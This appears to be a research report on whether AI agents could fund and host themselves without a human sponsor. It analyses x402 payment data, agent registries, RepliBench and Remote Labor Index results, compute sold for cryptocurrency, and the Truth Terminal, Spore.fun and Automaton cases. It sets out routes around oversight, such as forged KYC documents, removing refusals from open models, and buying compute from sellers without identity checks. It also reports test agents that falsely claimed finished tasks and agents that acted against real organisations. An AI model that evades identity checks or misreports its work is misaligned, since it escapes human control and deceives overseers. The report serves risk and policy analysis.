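Three wallets account for most of the first row. In November 2025 they paid themselves about 27 million times, and all three stopped within two seconds of each other. The largest group in the second row belongs to an operator called lnpay. A funder gave 337 wallets $40 or $50 each. The wallets made 31.6 million payments to a single recipient, which returned 98% of the money to the funder.

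Ling and colleagues measure how much a group inflates the count by dividing all its payments by those that leave it:

inflation = N / N_out.

The inflation factor is a group's total number of payments divided by the number that went to outsiders, so it is 1 if every payment goes to an outsider. A group connected to the operator t54 made 29.5 million payments, of which 272,779 went to outsiders, so its inflation factor was about 108.

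Inflating the number of payments costs very little because facilitators usually pay the network fees. Ling and colleagues estimate that someone could reproduce all 136.7 million payments for about $356,000 in fees, or $143,000 with a second sampling method. Services and projects also have a reason to inflate the number, since public websites rank services by it and some projects use such figures to promote their tokens. In January 2026, Coinbase's facilitator began to charge for each payment. The daily count dropped by about 684,000, the largest lasting fall in the data, though some of the busiest groups were closing down at about the same time. The charge is now a tenth of a cent per payment after the first 1,000 each month. This is enough to discourage pointless payments but would add less than 2% to the average payment that Jin and colleagues found.

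The second row does not prove fraud, because a company that keeps wallets for many real customers might also fund them all from one account and collect their payments in one place. Ling and colleagues therefore recalculated the result without groups linked only by a shared funder. Payments within a group still made up 72% of the total, down from 85%.

The number of paying addresses also fell while the number of payments rose sharply. In October 2025, 175,234 addresses made an average of 23 payments each. In December, 46,791 addresses made an average of 920. Jin and colleagues counted 16,892 payers in the summer, so the number had barely recovered from its January low of 14,581.

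### From $42 billion to $188,000

An x402 payment looks the same on the ledger as any other authorized USDC transfer, because the web request that makes it an x402 payment happens off the ledger. Researchers therefore have to choose a rule for which transfers to count, and the total depends almost entirely on that rule. Ling and colleagues applied several rules to the same 280 days of transfers on Base.

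| What the rule counts | Total value |
|---|---|
| Every USDC transfer from an address that ever submitted an authorized payment | $42.3 billion |
| Every authorized USDC payment | $772 million |
| Authorized payments submitted by a listed facilitator | $44.1 million |
| The same, without payments that were provably circular | $20.3 million |
| Payments that left the payer's linked group | $12.8 million |
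| Payments that left the group and reached a service in Coinbase's public catalogue | $188,000 |

Ling and colleagues conclude that the real trade lies between $188,000 and $20.3 million. The lower figure is probably too low, since some real services are not in the catalogue. The higher figure includes all the money that moved within linked groups without returning to where it started. At $2 per GPU per hour, the lower figure would have paid for 14 GPUs running throughout the period, and the higher figure for about 1,500.

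Earlier figures differ for similar reasons. Li and colleagues report more than 100 million payments, worth $24 million in total, in the seven months after x402's launch in May 2025. *The honest number behind AI agent payments*, by Levine, gives $24 million as the reported total for 30 days. Levine found only $3 million on the blockchain for those 30 days, and $1.6 million after removing wash trades, in which someone trades with themselves. If the $24 million was a seven-month total mistakenly presented as a monthly one, that may explain much of the gap. Levine works for a16z crypto, which invests in cryptocurrency companies, so he had no obvious reason to make the market look small.

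The trading firm Keyrock estimates a higher total, $73 million. Ling and colleagues' totals for Base and Solana, the other main blockchain for x402, add up to $53 million by June 2026. Keyrock presumably covered a longer period, included more blockchains or used a looser definition.

Estimates of the artificial share also vary. Four Pillars, a research firm, reports that the data company Artemis classed an average of 64% of x402 transactions as manipulated between November 2025 and February 2026, and 90% on the worst day. Artemis keeps its method secret so that projects can't evade it, so outsiders can't check it. Forkast gives Artemis's estimate as about half, and cites a range of $28,000 to $40,000 for real daily volume. Jin and colleagues' daily average for Base is below that range even though they removed no artificial payments. Trade may have declined, or the range may include payments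 on other blockchains.

These totals also omit some real payments. *Anduin* (2026), a proposal for rating sellers in agent markets, combines lists of facilitators and sellers but acknowledges that it misses some payments when neither party is on a list. Coinbase now lets sellers combine thousands of small payments into one blockchain transaction. Dune's *agentic payments*, the documentation for a widely used payment dataset, also covers a rival standard called MPP, which can record usage off the blockchain and settle the bill later. As more sellers adopt these methods, the number of transactions will become a less reliable measure of the number of purchases.

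### Coinbase's share of the traffic

Unlike Jin and colleagues, who studied one month, Ling and colleagues studied a longer period and broke their data down by facilitator. These are the facilitators' shares on Base.

| Facilitator | Share of payments | Share of value |
|---|---|---|
| Coinbase | 63.5% | 63.2% |
| PayAI | 17.2% | 9.9% |
| Daydreams | 8.6% | 6.3% |
| Heurist | 5.8% | 0.1% |
| Virtuals Protocol | 1.5% | 9.8% |
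| Meridian | 0.1% | 6.8% |
| 24 others | 3.3% | 3.9% |

On Solana, the facilitator Dexter handled 68% of payments and PayAI 29%, while Coinbase handled under 2%. The market has therefore concentrated as Denton predicted, but around different companies on each blockchain.

Wang and colleagues add that 93% of the 53,576 seller addresses they observed used only one facilitator. If Coinbase rejected an agent's address, the agent would lose every seller that relied on Coinbase alone. Wang and colleagues interpret the figure as a sign of lock-in, but it may only show that most sellers had no reason to look for a second facilitator. Changing facilitators should also be much easier for sellers than changing banks was for the spam merchants, because facilitators have no chargebacks to cover and so less reason to be careful about their customers.

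Most of the traffic counted in these shares is payments within linked groups. Nobody has published shares for independent trade alone, which would be a better guide to how many sellers an agent would lose.

### Agents, scripts and people

The ledger does not show what kind of buyer signed a payment. A language model that chose a service after comparing several, a script that pays every minute, and a person who clicked a button would all produce the same kind of valid signature.

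Investigators of fake trading usually look for identical amounts, regular timing and activity at all hours. Ling and colleagues point out that a genuine agent would show these signs too. Its work might require it to pay a fixed tenth of a cent for each request, thousands of times a day.

The timing of payments suggests which payers were real customers. The study scored each frequent payer on how unevenly it spread its payments over the day, with 0 meaning evenly around the clock. The typical score was 0.08 for payers whose payments were provably circular, 0.12 for those in other linked groups, and 0.79 for payers of advertised services that belonged to no known group. This last group, the most credible customers, roughly followed human hours, so people probably started many of these purchases, directly or by giving an agent a task.

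An agent without a sponsor would have no reason to stop at night, so its payments might look more like artificial payments. Searching for such agents by selecting x402 payers that are active around the clock would also find many scripts that move money between their owner's wallets.

### A register of mostly inactive agents

ERC-8004, a standard that went live on Ethereum in January 2026, lets anyone register an agent on a blockchain, list the services it offers and publish ratings of other agents. *Can Trustless Agents Be Trusted?* (Xiong, Li and colleagues, 2026) examined all 173,473 registrations on Ethereum, BNB Smart Chain and Base up to 13 May 2026.

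Most of the registrations were placeholders. Only 3% of those on Ethereum, 4% on BNB Smart Chain and 15% on Base had a valid registration file that listed at least one service. On Ethereum, 53% had no file. By August, Jin and colleagues counted 386,665 registrations on 26 blockchains, but that total is a poor guide to the number of working agents.

The ratings are no more reliable. A wallet can rate any agent it does not own or operate, even if it has never bought anything from that agent. A rating on Base typically costs about a quarter of a cent. Xiong and colleagues flagged reviewers who had received their first coins from the same source, directly or through other wallets. These reviewers made up 74% of all reviewers on Ethereum, 59% on BNB Smart Chain and 91% on Base. On Base, 87% of the rated agents had ratings only from flagged reviewers. Reviewers with the same funder may have different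 owners, but many of the largest groups also gave the same scores and labels to one agent after another.

Xiong and colleagues also measured the earnings of registered agents on Base whose payments they could link to a single agent's wallet. These agents had received a median of $0.70 and a mean of $16.74. The mean would cover about four hours of a $100 daily budget. The figures leave out payments to shared wallets and jobs paid through an intermediary contract, so they understate what some agents earned.

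### Tying an agent to a person

Registration under ERC-8004 ties an agent only to a wallet address, whereas card companies start with a customer whom a bank has already identified. Visa Intelligent Commerce and Mastercard Agent Pay let an agent pay with a token, a substitute card number that the network can limit or cancel without cancelling the card. Visa's Trusted Agent Protocol has agents sign their messages to shops, which helps shops tell these agents from other bots. In Google's Agent Payments Protocol (AP2), the user signs a mandate that records what the agent may buy, either by approving a specific basket or by setting conditions in advance.

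An agent without a sponsor could not honestly get a token, since it has no card for the token to replace. It might still persuade or pay someone to lend it one, as laundering networks do with exchange accounts. AP2 also supports payments without cards, and Levine notes that Google has built x402 into it. When a payment comes from a self-hosted wallet, the signature on a mandate identifies a person only if someone has checked whose key it is.

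Cards cannot replace x402 for very small purchases. Jin and colleagues cite Stripe's standard American rate for online cards of 2.9% plus 30 cents. On the average payment in their study, 5.5 cents, that fee would be more than five times the price. On a $50 server bill it would be $1.75, so sellers of compute have little reason to give up cards. Disputes are a harder problem, and Visa concedes in *agentic payments from the ground up* that no settled way exists to reverse a payment that went wrong after passing through a chain of agents.

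"Know your agent" schemes would extend KYC to programs, however they pay, by giving each agent a credential that shows whom it represents and what it may do. a16z crypto's *The missing infrastructure for AI agents* describes existing efforts as fragmented, with no widely adopted method that works across platforms. Denton's plan to have owners register their agents' wallets is a compulsory version of the same idea.

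Such a credential would stop an unsponsored agent only if sellers refused buyers without one. Today a seller that did so would turn away nearly all its x402 customers, including the honest ones. Sellers might start requiring credentials if a law made them do so or if most legitimate agents already had them. Even then, the issuer would have to check the person behind the agent about as carefully as an exchange should, or the credentials would be no more useful than ERC-8004 ratings.

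### Where the first coins come from

If an agent's wallet gets its first coins from an exchange, investigators can ask the exchange who withdrew them. No published study measures how many agents' wallets got their first coins from an exchange, from another person's wallet or from a paying customer. Such a count would show how often agents depend on an on-ramp to get started.

The existing evidence comes from studies with other aims. Ling and colleagues found that the three wallets that paid themselves in November 2025 were first funded by the exchanges Binance and Gate. On Solana, one wallet sent the first funds to 57% of the 227,133 paying addresses. Both findings concern mostly artificial traffic, so they may not apply to agents doing real work.

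A better study would have to define how far back to trace an agent's funds. Suppose an owner withdraws $10,000 from an exchange to one wallet and sends $40 from there to each of 250 agents. A researcher who traces the money back one step will count none of the agents as funded by an exchange, but tracing it back one more step will raise the count to all 250. With enough steps, nearly every coin can be traced to an exchange, including coins that an agent earned from a stranger. The researcher would need to stop where the coins changed owners, but the ledger does not show where that happened.

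x402 has made it easier to start without an exchange. A wallet on Ethereum or Base normally needs some ether to pay network fees before it can send stablecoins, so a new user has to get two kinds of coin. Under x402 the facilitator usually pays the fee, and an agent can spend the stablecoins from its first sale without owning any ether. It still has to find a customer.

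## Tests of whether AI models can obtain money and accounts

An agent with no cryptocurrency can get its first coins by selling something, persuading someone to send them, stealing them, or opening an account at an exchange. Researchers have tested AI models on versions of all four. A model may be good at spending cryptocurrency but unable to pass an exchange's identity check, in which case on-ramps would limit it only when it needed to use one.

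### Wallets and identity checks in RepliBench

In 2025 the UK government's AI Security Institute published *RepliBench*, a set of tests for the skills an AI model would need to copy itself across the internet. *RepliBench* divides these skills into obtaining the model's weights (the numbers that make up a trained model), getting money or compute, installing copies on new machines, and keeping the copies running. The institute tested seven leading models on the benchmark's 20 families of tasks.

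One AISI task requires the model to sign up for Amazon's cloud service, including e-mail and text-message verification. Another requires it to create a bitcoin wallet and send a payment. In the identity task, the model has to fool a simple know-your-customer (KYC) system with a fabricated ID and a matching selfie. AISI ran the tests on isolated computers and used simulated payment companies and cloud providers where it could.

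The models handled cryptocurrency payments well, navigated compute sellers' websites and rented machines of a suitable size. They sometimes persuaded simulated people to give them money. But they failed the identity check completely, often submitting crude, unconvincing images. AISI concluded that they would struggle to access the traditional financial system without human help.

This supports Denton's view of the ramps. However, an agent that earned cryptocurrency and found a hosting provider that accepted it would have needed only to make payments and rent servers, which models could already do in 2025.

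The best model scored above 50% on 15 of the 20 families, and on 9 of them in their hardest versions. These scores are more generous than they sound, because they give the chance that at least one of ten attempts succeeds. If each attempt independently succeeds with probability p, the score is

1 − (1 − p)¹⁰,

which reaches 50% when p is only 6.7%. Ten tries are realistic for a web form that anyone can fill in again. An exchange might block an applicant after the first forged document, although the applicant could then go to another exchange.

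Marino and Juels would treat access to cryptocurrency as a dangerous capability in itself, because coins are easily exchanged for goods and services. They note that tests of self-replication already include setting up a Bitcoin wallet. However, setting up a wallet does not show that a model can obtain funds to put in it.

### Failing a check and declining to try

Models scored low on some RepliBench tasks for reasons other than a lack of skill. AISI saw models claim to have finished tasks they had never started, skip steps that seemed unethical, and refuse to continue after detecting that their environment was simulated.

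A model's score is a × s, where a is the share of attempts in which it really tries and s is its success rate when it does. A score of 10% could come from a model that always tries and succeeds one time in ten, or from one that tries one time in ten and always succeeds. An exchange is fairly well defended against the first model, but its only protection from the second is the model's reluctance, which someone may be able to remove.

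Refusals are easiest to remove from open-weight models, whose weights anyone can download. In its Frontier AI Trends Report of December 2025, AISI wrote that basic techniques can cheaply strip out a model's trained refusals, and it put the best open models four to eight months behind the best closed ones. An agent without a sponsor would have good reason to run on an open model, because the developer of a closed one could cut off its access. Tests with refusals switched off are therefore a better guide to what such an agent could do than tests of the public version, which are more useful for predicting what an ordinary customer's agent will do.

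A model could also deliberately hide a skill. AISI searched more than 2,700 transcripts of its tests for reasoning about doing badly on purpose and found none, though a few models behaved differently once they noticed they were being tested.

### Higher scores since 2023

The Trends Report also updated the RepliBench results. On 11 of the 20 evaluations, the best model from early 2023 succeeded less than 5% of the time, while by summer 2025 two models succeeded more than 60% of the time. AISI averaged these rates over repeated attempts, so they are stricter than the ten-try scores. The models were best at obtaining money and compute, and worse at installing copies of themselves and keeping access to the machines.

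The report does not name the models, and its averages do not separate the identity check from other tasks, so the rise to 60% doesn't show whether any model now passes it. AISI had expected scores on that check to improve substantially because better image generators came out soon after the first tests. FinCEN's warnings about deepfaked documents also suggest that the early 2025 result of complete failure is out of date. But a test that lasts a few hours cannot show whether a real exchange would lock the account a month later.

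AISI's *5 key findings from our first Frontier AI Trends Report* says that even a perfect score would not prove that a model could copy itself across the real internet, or that it would try to without being told. The tests also leave out paid human help, which could make a model more capable than its score suggests. An agent with some money would not need to forge anything to get an exchange account, because it could pay someone to open one, as laundering networks do.

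AI companies publish their own tests in documents called system cards. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Opus 4.8 groups the evaluations done under the company's scaling policy into chemical and biological weapons, automated AI research, and high-stakes misalignment, with no separate heading for obtaining money. Anthropic's risk report for the earlier Opus 4.6 names eight pathways to harm, one of which is a model copying itself out of the company and then operating alone. Neither the headings nor this pathway provides a success rate for opening an account, so the public evidence on identity checks still comes mainly from the 2025 tests.

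Testing agents on real exchanges would provide stronger evidence, but testers would have to deceive real companies and might lose control of the test. In July 2026, AISI gave agents a cybersecurity challenge with open internet access and some safety filters disabled. In 10 of 122 runs, an agent took unsanctioned action against real people and organisations, according to AISI's *Incident Report*. This was a hacking exercise, so the 8% rate cannot be applied to financial tasks, but the incidents are a good reason to test agents against simulated banks.

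### Selling freelance work

An agent that can sell its work for cryptocurrency doesn't need to pass an exchange's check. *Remote Labor Index* (Mazeika, Gatti and colleagues, 2025) is the best-known test of whether models can do paid work. It uses 240 projects that professionals, mostly freelancers on the website Upwork, had already completed. The projects included architectural plans, animated advertisements, product designs and data analysis. The typical project took a person 11.5 hours and cost $200, but a few large ones raised the averages to 28.9 hours and $632.60.

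The model receives the client's brief and files and produces the work. Human evaluators compare the model's work with the professional's version and decide whether a reasonable client would accept the model's work. The automation rate is the share of projects that pass.

In October 2025 the best agent, Manus, had a rate of 2.5%, or 6 of 240 projects. Claude Fable 5 reached 15.8% in July 2026. By late October, Claude Opus 5.5 led the leaderboard kept by Scale Labs, which runs the human grading, with 21.25% (51 projects), more than eight times the best score a year earlier. GPT-6 Astra was second with 20.83%.

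Better models don't account for all of this. The first agents could spend at most $30 on each project, according to Scale Labs' *Remote Labor Index (RLI)*. For the July results, the Center for AI Safety's *A Significant Increase in Digital Labor Automation* describes budgets of $50 or $150 and up to 24 hours per project. The agents also had a desktop with more than 30 professional programs, and a second agent criticised the work until it approved the result or the money ran out. A self-funding agent could use the same setup but would have to pay for it with its own money.

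The test also gives the model the job, which an agent would otherwise have to win for itself. Mazeika and colleagues recruited freelancers with verified Upwork accounts, who had completed 89 jobs on average. A new agent would have no such record and might be unable to get an account. The index also excludes work that involves talking to the client, such as tutoring and customer service. *What do “economic value” benchmarks tell us?* (Brand and Burnham, 2026) concludes that the tasks are so self-contained that even high scores would not mean AI could do a whole digital job from start to finish.

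A newer test, reported in *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?* (Hong, 2026), tried six models on the research group Epoch AI's own work. None met the standard Epoch expects of its employees, but two Claude models matched a contractor at analysing a data centre. An agent that sells its services one job at a time only has to be as good as a contractor.

### Revenue and the cost of failed attempts

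A self-funding agent has to earn at least what it spends, and a high automation rate doesn't guarantee that. Qu and colleagues say no comprehensive benchmark measures revenue and operating costs together, but the July results allow a rough comparison of the two. Each model's automation rate multiplied by the average project price is what it would earn per attempt if clients paid the full human price for acceptable work and nothing for the rest.

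| Model | Projects accepted | Average revenue per attempt | Spending cap per attempt |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.5 | 6.3% | $40 | $50 |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 8.3% | $53 | $50 |
| Claude Fable 5 | 15.8% | $100 | $150 |

If every attempt cost as much as the cap allowed, Fable 5 would have had the highest revenue and the largest loss. Real costs were lower, because the Center for AI Safety set the caps so that not too many projects would reach them. The revenue figures could be too high, because they are based on the assumption that the accepted projects were worth as much as the average one. At the typical price of $200, Fable 5 would earn only $32 per attempt. Agents would also compete with each other, which would push prices below what the human freelancers charged.

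On the same assumptions, Opus 5.5's rate of 21.25% would bring in about $134 per attempt. That would be a profit of about $84 if an attempt costs $50, or a loss of about $16 if it costs $150.

The Remote Labor Index has a measure of its own that includes costs, called autoflation. It gives the percentage by which a client could cut the total bill by using the cheapest method that works for each project, human or AI. Mazeika and colleagues define it as

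1 − Σ min(H, A) / Σ H,

where H is what the human charged for a project and A is the cost of the cheapest AI that completed it. If no AI completed it, A is infinite and the client pays the human.

Suppose an AI attempts ten $200 projects at a cost of $50 each and completes two. The client's bill falls from $2,000 to $1,700, so autoflation is 15%. But the formula leaves out the $400 cost of the eight failed attempts. An agent that took on all ten projects would earn $400, spend $500 and lose $100. So an AI that saves clients money can still lose money as an agent that pays for its own failed attempts.

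The agent could earn more by choosing its jobs. In the first round of tests, Scale Labs found that most successes were in audio work, image generation, report writing and data retrieval. If an agent took only $200 jobs and succeeded at half of them, it would earn $100 per attempt on average, twice the cost of a $50 run.

An agent doing freelance work would also have to recognise bad work before delivering it, and current models are poor at this. The Center for AI Safety built an automated judge and tuned it to agree with human evaluators on older models' work. The judge accepted 17.9% of GPT-5.5's projects, while humans accepted 6.25%. An agent that used this judge to decide what to deliver would therefore have at least 65% of its deliveries rejected, which would soon ruin its reputation on a freelance website.

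Costs also depend heavily on the model. Kan, Megalaa and colleagues (2026) write in *Evaluating Recent Model Releases on GDPx* that Fable 5.2 is already too expensive to justify for many tasks. The cheaper MiniMax M2.5 can run for about a dollar an hour in some configurations, according to Qu and colleagues. Running it around the clock would cost $24 a day, so an agent using it would need to earn far less than the one with a $100 daily budget in the earlier examples, but it could do fewer of the jobs that pay well.

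### Businesses run by models

Running a business tests a longer chain of decisions than a single commission does. In the Vending-Bench simulation, a model manages a vending-machine company over many months, ordering stock and setting prices, and its score is the money it ends up with. Claude Fable 5 performed best at its "high" effort setting rather than at the maximum. The simulation provides starting money and somewhere to keep it, both of which an agent without a sponsor would lack.

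AI agents have earned some revenue in real ventures. Qu and colleagues cite an agent that wrote and published more than 2,000 blog posts and earned about $200 in a week, or roughly 10 cents a post. Running a model that costs a dollar an hour for the whole week would use up $168 of that. The money came through a publishing platform, so the agent presumably relied on someone's account to collect it.

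Marino and Juels describe a more lucrative case, an agent named Terminal of Truths. It had a wallet containing a joke cryptocurrency, promoted the coin online and raised its value to over $1 million. It needed no client or employer, but someone else had supplied the wallet. The value of such a coin also overstates what its owner can spend, because selling a large amount at once would drive the price down. One success is weak evidence about the average agent, since agents whose coins remain worthless don't get news coverage.

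### Taking coins from faulty contracts

A mistake in a smart contract's code can let a stranger take the coins the contract holds. The thief needs no account or customers, and the coins arrive in a self-hosted wallet without passing through an on-ramp. Marino and Juels cite several studies from 2025 and 2026 of AI agents exploiting such flaws. If agents could do this reliably, strict identity checks at exchanges would not stop them from getting their first coins.

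Success in a test does not show that a model can earn a reliable income. Allen and colleagues report that AI methods for detecting faulty contracts work best in controlled settings with plenty of training data. If a model is tested on a contract that thieves have already robbed, its training data may include descriptions of the theft. If the testers point it to a contract they know is faulty, it doesn't have to search for one, and that search could be the most expensive part.

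As in freelance work, an agent makes many failed attempts for each success. In a hypothetical case, an agent that examines 1,000 contracts at $2 each and finds one flaw worth $3,000 makes a profit of $1,000. If the contract's owner or a rival thief reaches the flaw first half the time, the agent's average revenue falls to $1,500 and it loses $500 on average. Cheaper models would lower the cost of searching for the agent, but also for owners and rivals.

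A theft gives investigators a starting point and gives stablecoin issuers legal grounds to freeze the coins, so an agent that steals its coins loses the main advantage an honest agent has over the authorities. If exchanges refused the stolen coins, the agent would have to find a compute seller that accepts cryptocurrency and doesn't check where it came from.

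## Compute sold for cryptocurrency and agents that fund themselves

An agent with coins in its own wallet can buy compute without an exchange if it finds a seller who accepts them. Sellers differ in which payments they accept, what customer information they ask for, and how much compute they have available.

### Where an agent could buy

An agent needs a server to run its own program and a language model for the program to call. The server can be cheap, but the model needs GPUs. The agent could rent GPUs and run an open-weight model itself, or pay another company per request to use a model that the company runs. One GPU at $2 an hour costs $48 a day and large models need several, so an agent that spends $100 a day would usually save money by paying per request.

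| Seller | Usual payment | What it usually asks of a customer | Rough capacity |
|---|---|---|---|
| Large clouds | Card or invoice | E-mail address, telephone number, and a card or bank account in someone's name | Well over a million GPUs |
| Smaller GPU renters | Card, sometimes cryptocurrency | E-mail address and payment details, more if an order looks suspicious | No published total |
| Resellers of model access | Card, sometimes cryptocurrency | E-mail address, in some cases only a wallet | Whatever the models' hosts can supply |
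| Decentralized networks | Cryptocurrency | A wallet address | A few thousand active GPUs on one well-known network |

Amazon, Microsoft and Google normally charge a card or invoice a business, so they can rely on a bank having identified the customer. They also have far more capacity than the sellers that take cryptocurrency. As one indication of their scale, Wu reports that by the end of 2025, 11 publicly traded bitcoin mining companies had committed about 2,700 megawatts of power to AI, much of it through deals with Microsoft, Amazon and other cloud companies. If each GPU uses about 2 kilowatts, including its share of the cooling, that power could run 1.35 million GPUs, and the cloud companies have many other data centres.

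Anthropic or OpenAI can cut off a company that resells access to Claude or GPT, but anyone with enough GPUs can offer an open-weight model. *Afterlife Delegation Protocol* (Hu and Long, 2026) cites a service that already sells requests to open-weight models for cryptocurrency without requiring an account. An agent that used such a service would not need an identity to buy model access, which is often its largest expense.

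Decentralized compute networks are marketplaces run partly by programs on a blockchain. They pay owners of processors in tokens to rent out spare capacity. Hu and Rong (2025) note in *Spore in the Wild* that these owners range from data centres to people mining at home. The networks' own figures can greatly exaggerate their size. For example, io.net lists 327,000 registered devices, but Wu puts the number active on a typical day at 2,000 to 7,000, or about 2% of the list at most. In 2024 an attacker flooded the network with fake devices, and the list still includes them.

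A few thousand GPUs are a small fraction of a large cloud's capacity, but more than enough for a self-funding agent. At $2 per GPU-hour, renting 2,000 GPUs would cost $96,000 a day, and renting 7,000 would cost $336,000. If nobody else were using them, they could serve 960 to 3,360 agents that each spent $100 a day. A shortage of compute sold for cryptocurrency would therefore limit the number of such agents only once there were many.

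An agent training a large model would run into the shortage much sooner. That may be changing, since more than 70 independent operators on another network, Bittensor, jointly trained a 72-billion-parameter model in early 2026.

### Identity rules for cloud companies

Banks and exchanges have to identify their customers, but cloud companies in most countries have no general duty to do so. In January 2024 the US Commerce Department proposed such a duty for American cloud companies with foreign customers. These companies, and foreign companies that resell their services, would have to collect a customer's name, address, e-mail address, telephone number and means of payment, including any cryptocurrency wallet address. They would also have to report foreign customers who trained large AI models that could help with cyberattacks.

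The department had not finalized the rule by the end of 2025. In January 2025, President Trump revoked the executive order behind the duty to report AI training, but the duty to identify customers comes from an earlier order, issued in 2021.

If the rule took effect, it would apply directly to the agent's purchase, however the agent paid. A cloud company would have to determine whether a customer was foreign, and an agent without an owner could not answer honestly. But the rule would not cover a foreign host that uses its own machines, so it would probably mainly confine self-funding agents to the smaller and less reliable part of the market.

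### How sellers pay for power and hardware

Hosts that accept cryptocurrency still pay most of their bills in fiat money. Even companies that earn coins directly need off-ramps for large purchases. Wu cites a report that Core Scientific, a bitcoin mining company, planned to sell most of its bitcoin in 2026 to finance its move into AI.

How much a host has to convert depends on its other customers. Suppose that its dollar costs are a share k of its revenue, and that a share x of its revenue arrives in coins. Its other customers provide dollars equal to 1 − x of revenue, so the share of revenue it has to convert is

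max(0, x + k − 1).

If a host's costs are 80% of its revenue and a fifth of that revenue is in coins, it doesn't have to convert any of them, because card payments cover its costs and it can keep the coins as profit. If half the revenue is in coins, it has to convert 60% of them. If all of it is, the host has to convert 80%.

Pressure from exchanges would therefore have the least effect on an ordinary hosting company with a few customers who pay in cryptocurrency. But that company needs its bank and merchant accounts, so banks and card networks could influence it even if exchanges couldn't. A host that sells only for cryptocurrency has no merchant account and depends heavily on an exchange.

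An exchange could demand that such a host identify its customers. If the host refused, it might still sell its coins through a broker for 10% less than their market price. Suppose it used to charge $100 for compute and spend $80 of that on bills. It would now have to sell coins worth about $89 to pay those bills, so it would need to charge about $109 to have the same $20 left over. The agent would pay the higher price and keep running. The demand would stop the agent from buying the host's compute only if the host couldn't find a broker or decided that customers without identification weren't worth the trouble.

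Some decentralized networks depend on exchanges indirectly. Chutes, the leading part of Bittensor, pays its providers 20 to 40 times as much in token rewards as it earns from customers. If providers receive both, customers' payments make up less than 5% of their income. Providers who need dollars for electricity have to sell their tokens, which would be harder if an exchange stopped listing them. That could drive providers away and raise the price of compute for everyone on the network, including agents that no one had identified.

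This would be a blunt way to stop a few agents, since it would also hurt every other customer. It would work less well on someone who rents out a single GPU at home, pays the power bill from wages and keeps the tokens. The subsidies may also be temporary. Bittensor halved its daily rewards in December 2025, and networks that can cover their costs from customers' payments would have fewer tokens to sell.

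### Truth Terminal and its manager

Qu and colleagues find only limited evidence that agents can support themselves for long in realistic conditions. The best-known case is Truth Terminal, which Marino and Juels call Terminal of Truths. According to a viral post quoted by Daily Dot, the investor Marc Andreessen sent the agent $50,000 in bitcoin to help it "escape into the wild", and it then spawned a cryptocurrency worth $150 million.

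Other accounts give people a much larger role. Andy Ayrey, an artist and web designer in New Zealand, built the bot and released it on X in spring 2024. Helm, writing in The Information, calls Andreessen's money a gift, apparently meant to help fund Ayrey's project. The bot promoted the coin, GOAT, but IQ.wiki, an online cryptocurrency encyclopedia, says the bot did not directly create or launch it. According to Protos' *Marc Andreessen gave an AI agent $50,000 of bitcoin*, Ayrey has admitted that the bot is only semi-autonomous and often relies on human discretion.

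The bot's holdings were worth only about $832,000 when all GOAT coins together were worth more than $400 million, or roughly 0.2% of that total. Ayrey wrote that he managed the wallet himself and would transfer it to a trust or similar legal entity. IQ.wiki's *Truth Terminal* reports that the holdings were legally Ayrey's personal property, and that he set up a foundation to manage them. In January 2025, the seller of the bot's holdings of another joke coin arranged a private deal to avoid disturbing the market.

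Truth Terminal is good evidence that a bot can attract cryptocurrency without a customer or an on-ramp of its own, but poor evidence that a bot can support itself. A known person controlled the money and could have answered any bank's questions about it. Lazar (2024), in *The Rise and Fall (and Rise Again)*, places the project somewhere between performance art, alignment research and a pump-and-dump scheme, in which promoters talk up an asset before selling it. A more dramatic account has nevertheless spread into academic work, with Hu and Rong writing that the agent secured the investment independently and then issued the coin itself.

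### Spore.fun and its 13 descendants

Spore.fun came closer to an agent that buys its own compute. Marvin Tong and the team behind Phala, a network that rents out processors, launched it in December 2024. Its agents run in trusted execution environments, sealed parts of a processor that even the machine's owner cannot read, so an agent can keep a private key that nobody else knows.

Each agent starts by issuing its own joke coin and promoting it on X. Under the project's rules, an agent whose coin reaches a total value of $500,000 can create copies of itself with slightly altered settings. An agent that misses the target within a set period, such as 14 days, destroys itself. The agents pay for their compute with the money their coins bring in, so the traders who buy the coins are in effect funding it.

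The original agent had 13 descendants over four further generations. By 18 May 2025 only the original was still running, with $114,072 in its wallet. If it could spend that money at face value, it could buy about three years of compute at $100 a day.

Hu and Rong report that the developers intervened a good deal in the project, which Phala advertises as evolution "without human intervention". Automated traders known as snipers bought new coins the moment they appeared, which left little for ordinary buyers and ruined early launches. The developers rewrote the launch procedure twice to protect later generations. They also had a kill switch that could end any agent.

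Hu and Rong interviewed two of the developers and followed the original agent's 17,214 posts over four months, so their account is much more detailed than most reports of this kind. They explain how the agents were designed to pay for compute, but not how much the agents paid. The developers also belonged to the Phala team, which supplied the compute. Phala had an interest in the experiment's success and could have charged the agents less, or been more patient with them, than a stranger would. The case therefore shows that software can direct money from a coin to a server, but not that an independent seller would have kept the agents running.

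The agents also depended on X to find buyers. X limits how often an account can post, requires a verified phone number from accounts that use its developer tools, and bans accounts it considers inauthentic. Suspending the surviving agent's account could have cut off much of its income even if no exchange acted. Any agent that sells through one large website would have the same weakness.

An income from joke coins would be hard for many agents to copy. Traders were drawn partly by the novelty of an AI that had to earn its living, and that novelty would fade as more such agents appeared.

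### Automaton and the "no KYC" claim

Conway Research tried to turn the idea into a product with Automaton, a template that anyone can use to start an agent that pays its own bills. The agent checks its wallet at regular intervals, cuts spending when the balance is low and stops when the balance reaches zero. It uses x402 to buy servers and model access with stablecoins from the company's own marketplace, Conway Cloud. Bankless' *Autonomy vs. Guardrails* reports that Conway requires no account, identity check or human registration.

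The claim covers only Conway's dealings with its customer. The agent still depends on several other companies, any of which could stop it or force it to find a replacement.

| Company | What it can know | What it could do |
|---|---|---|
| Conway | The agent's wallet address and use of its servers | Refuse payment or turn off the server |
| Data centre, if Conway rents its machines | Conway's identity | Stop serving Conway |
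| Developer of a closed AI model | Conway's account and the requests it passes on | Close the account or block some requests |
| Stablecoin issuer | The agent's address and past transfers | Freeze the coins |

Conway itself needs bank accounts, suppliers and probably an off-ramp, so other businesses have to know who it is even if it doesn't know its customers. A regulator could serve Conway with a legal order and so reach every agent that buys from it. The template concentrates that risk further, because an agent that uses it as supplied buys only from Conway. *Conway's "Autonomous AI" Experiment*, a post on the exchange OKX, describes an open-source body attached to a closed-source vital system. Since the code is public, a programmer could adapt it to buy elsewhere.

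An agent that used an open-weight model would remove the model developer from the list, and it could keep its savings in a coin without an issuer. Wu cites an experiment by the Bitcoin Policy Institute, which put 9,000 scenarios about money to 36 language models. The models chose stablecoins for payments 53% of the time but bitcoin for long-term savings 79% of the time. The institute favours bitcoin, and a choice in a questionnaire is weak evidence of what an agent would do with real money.

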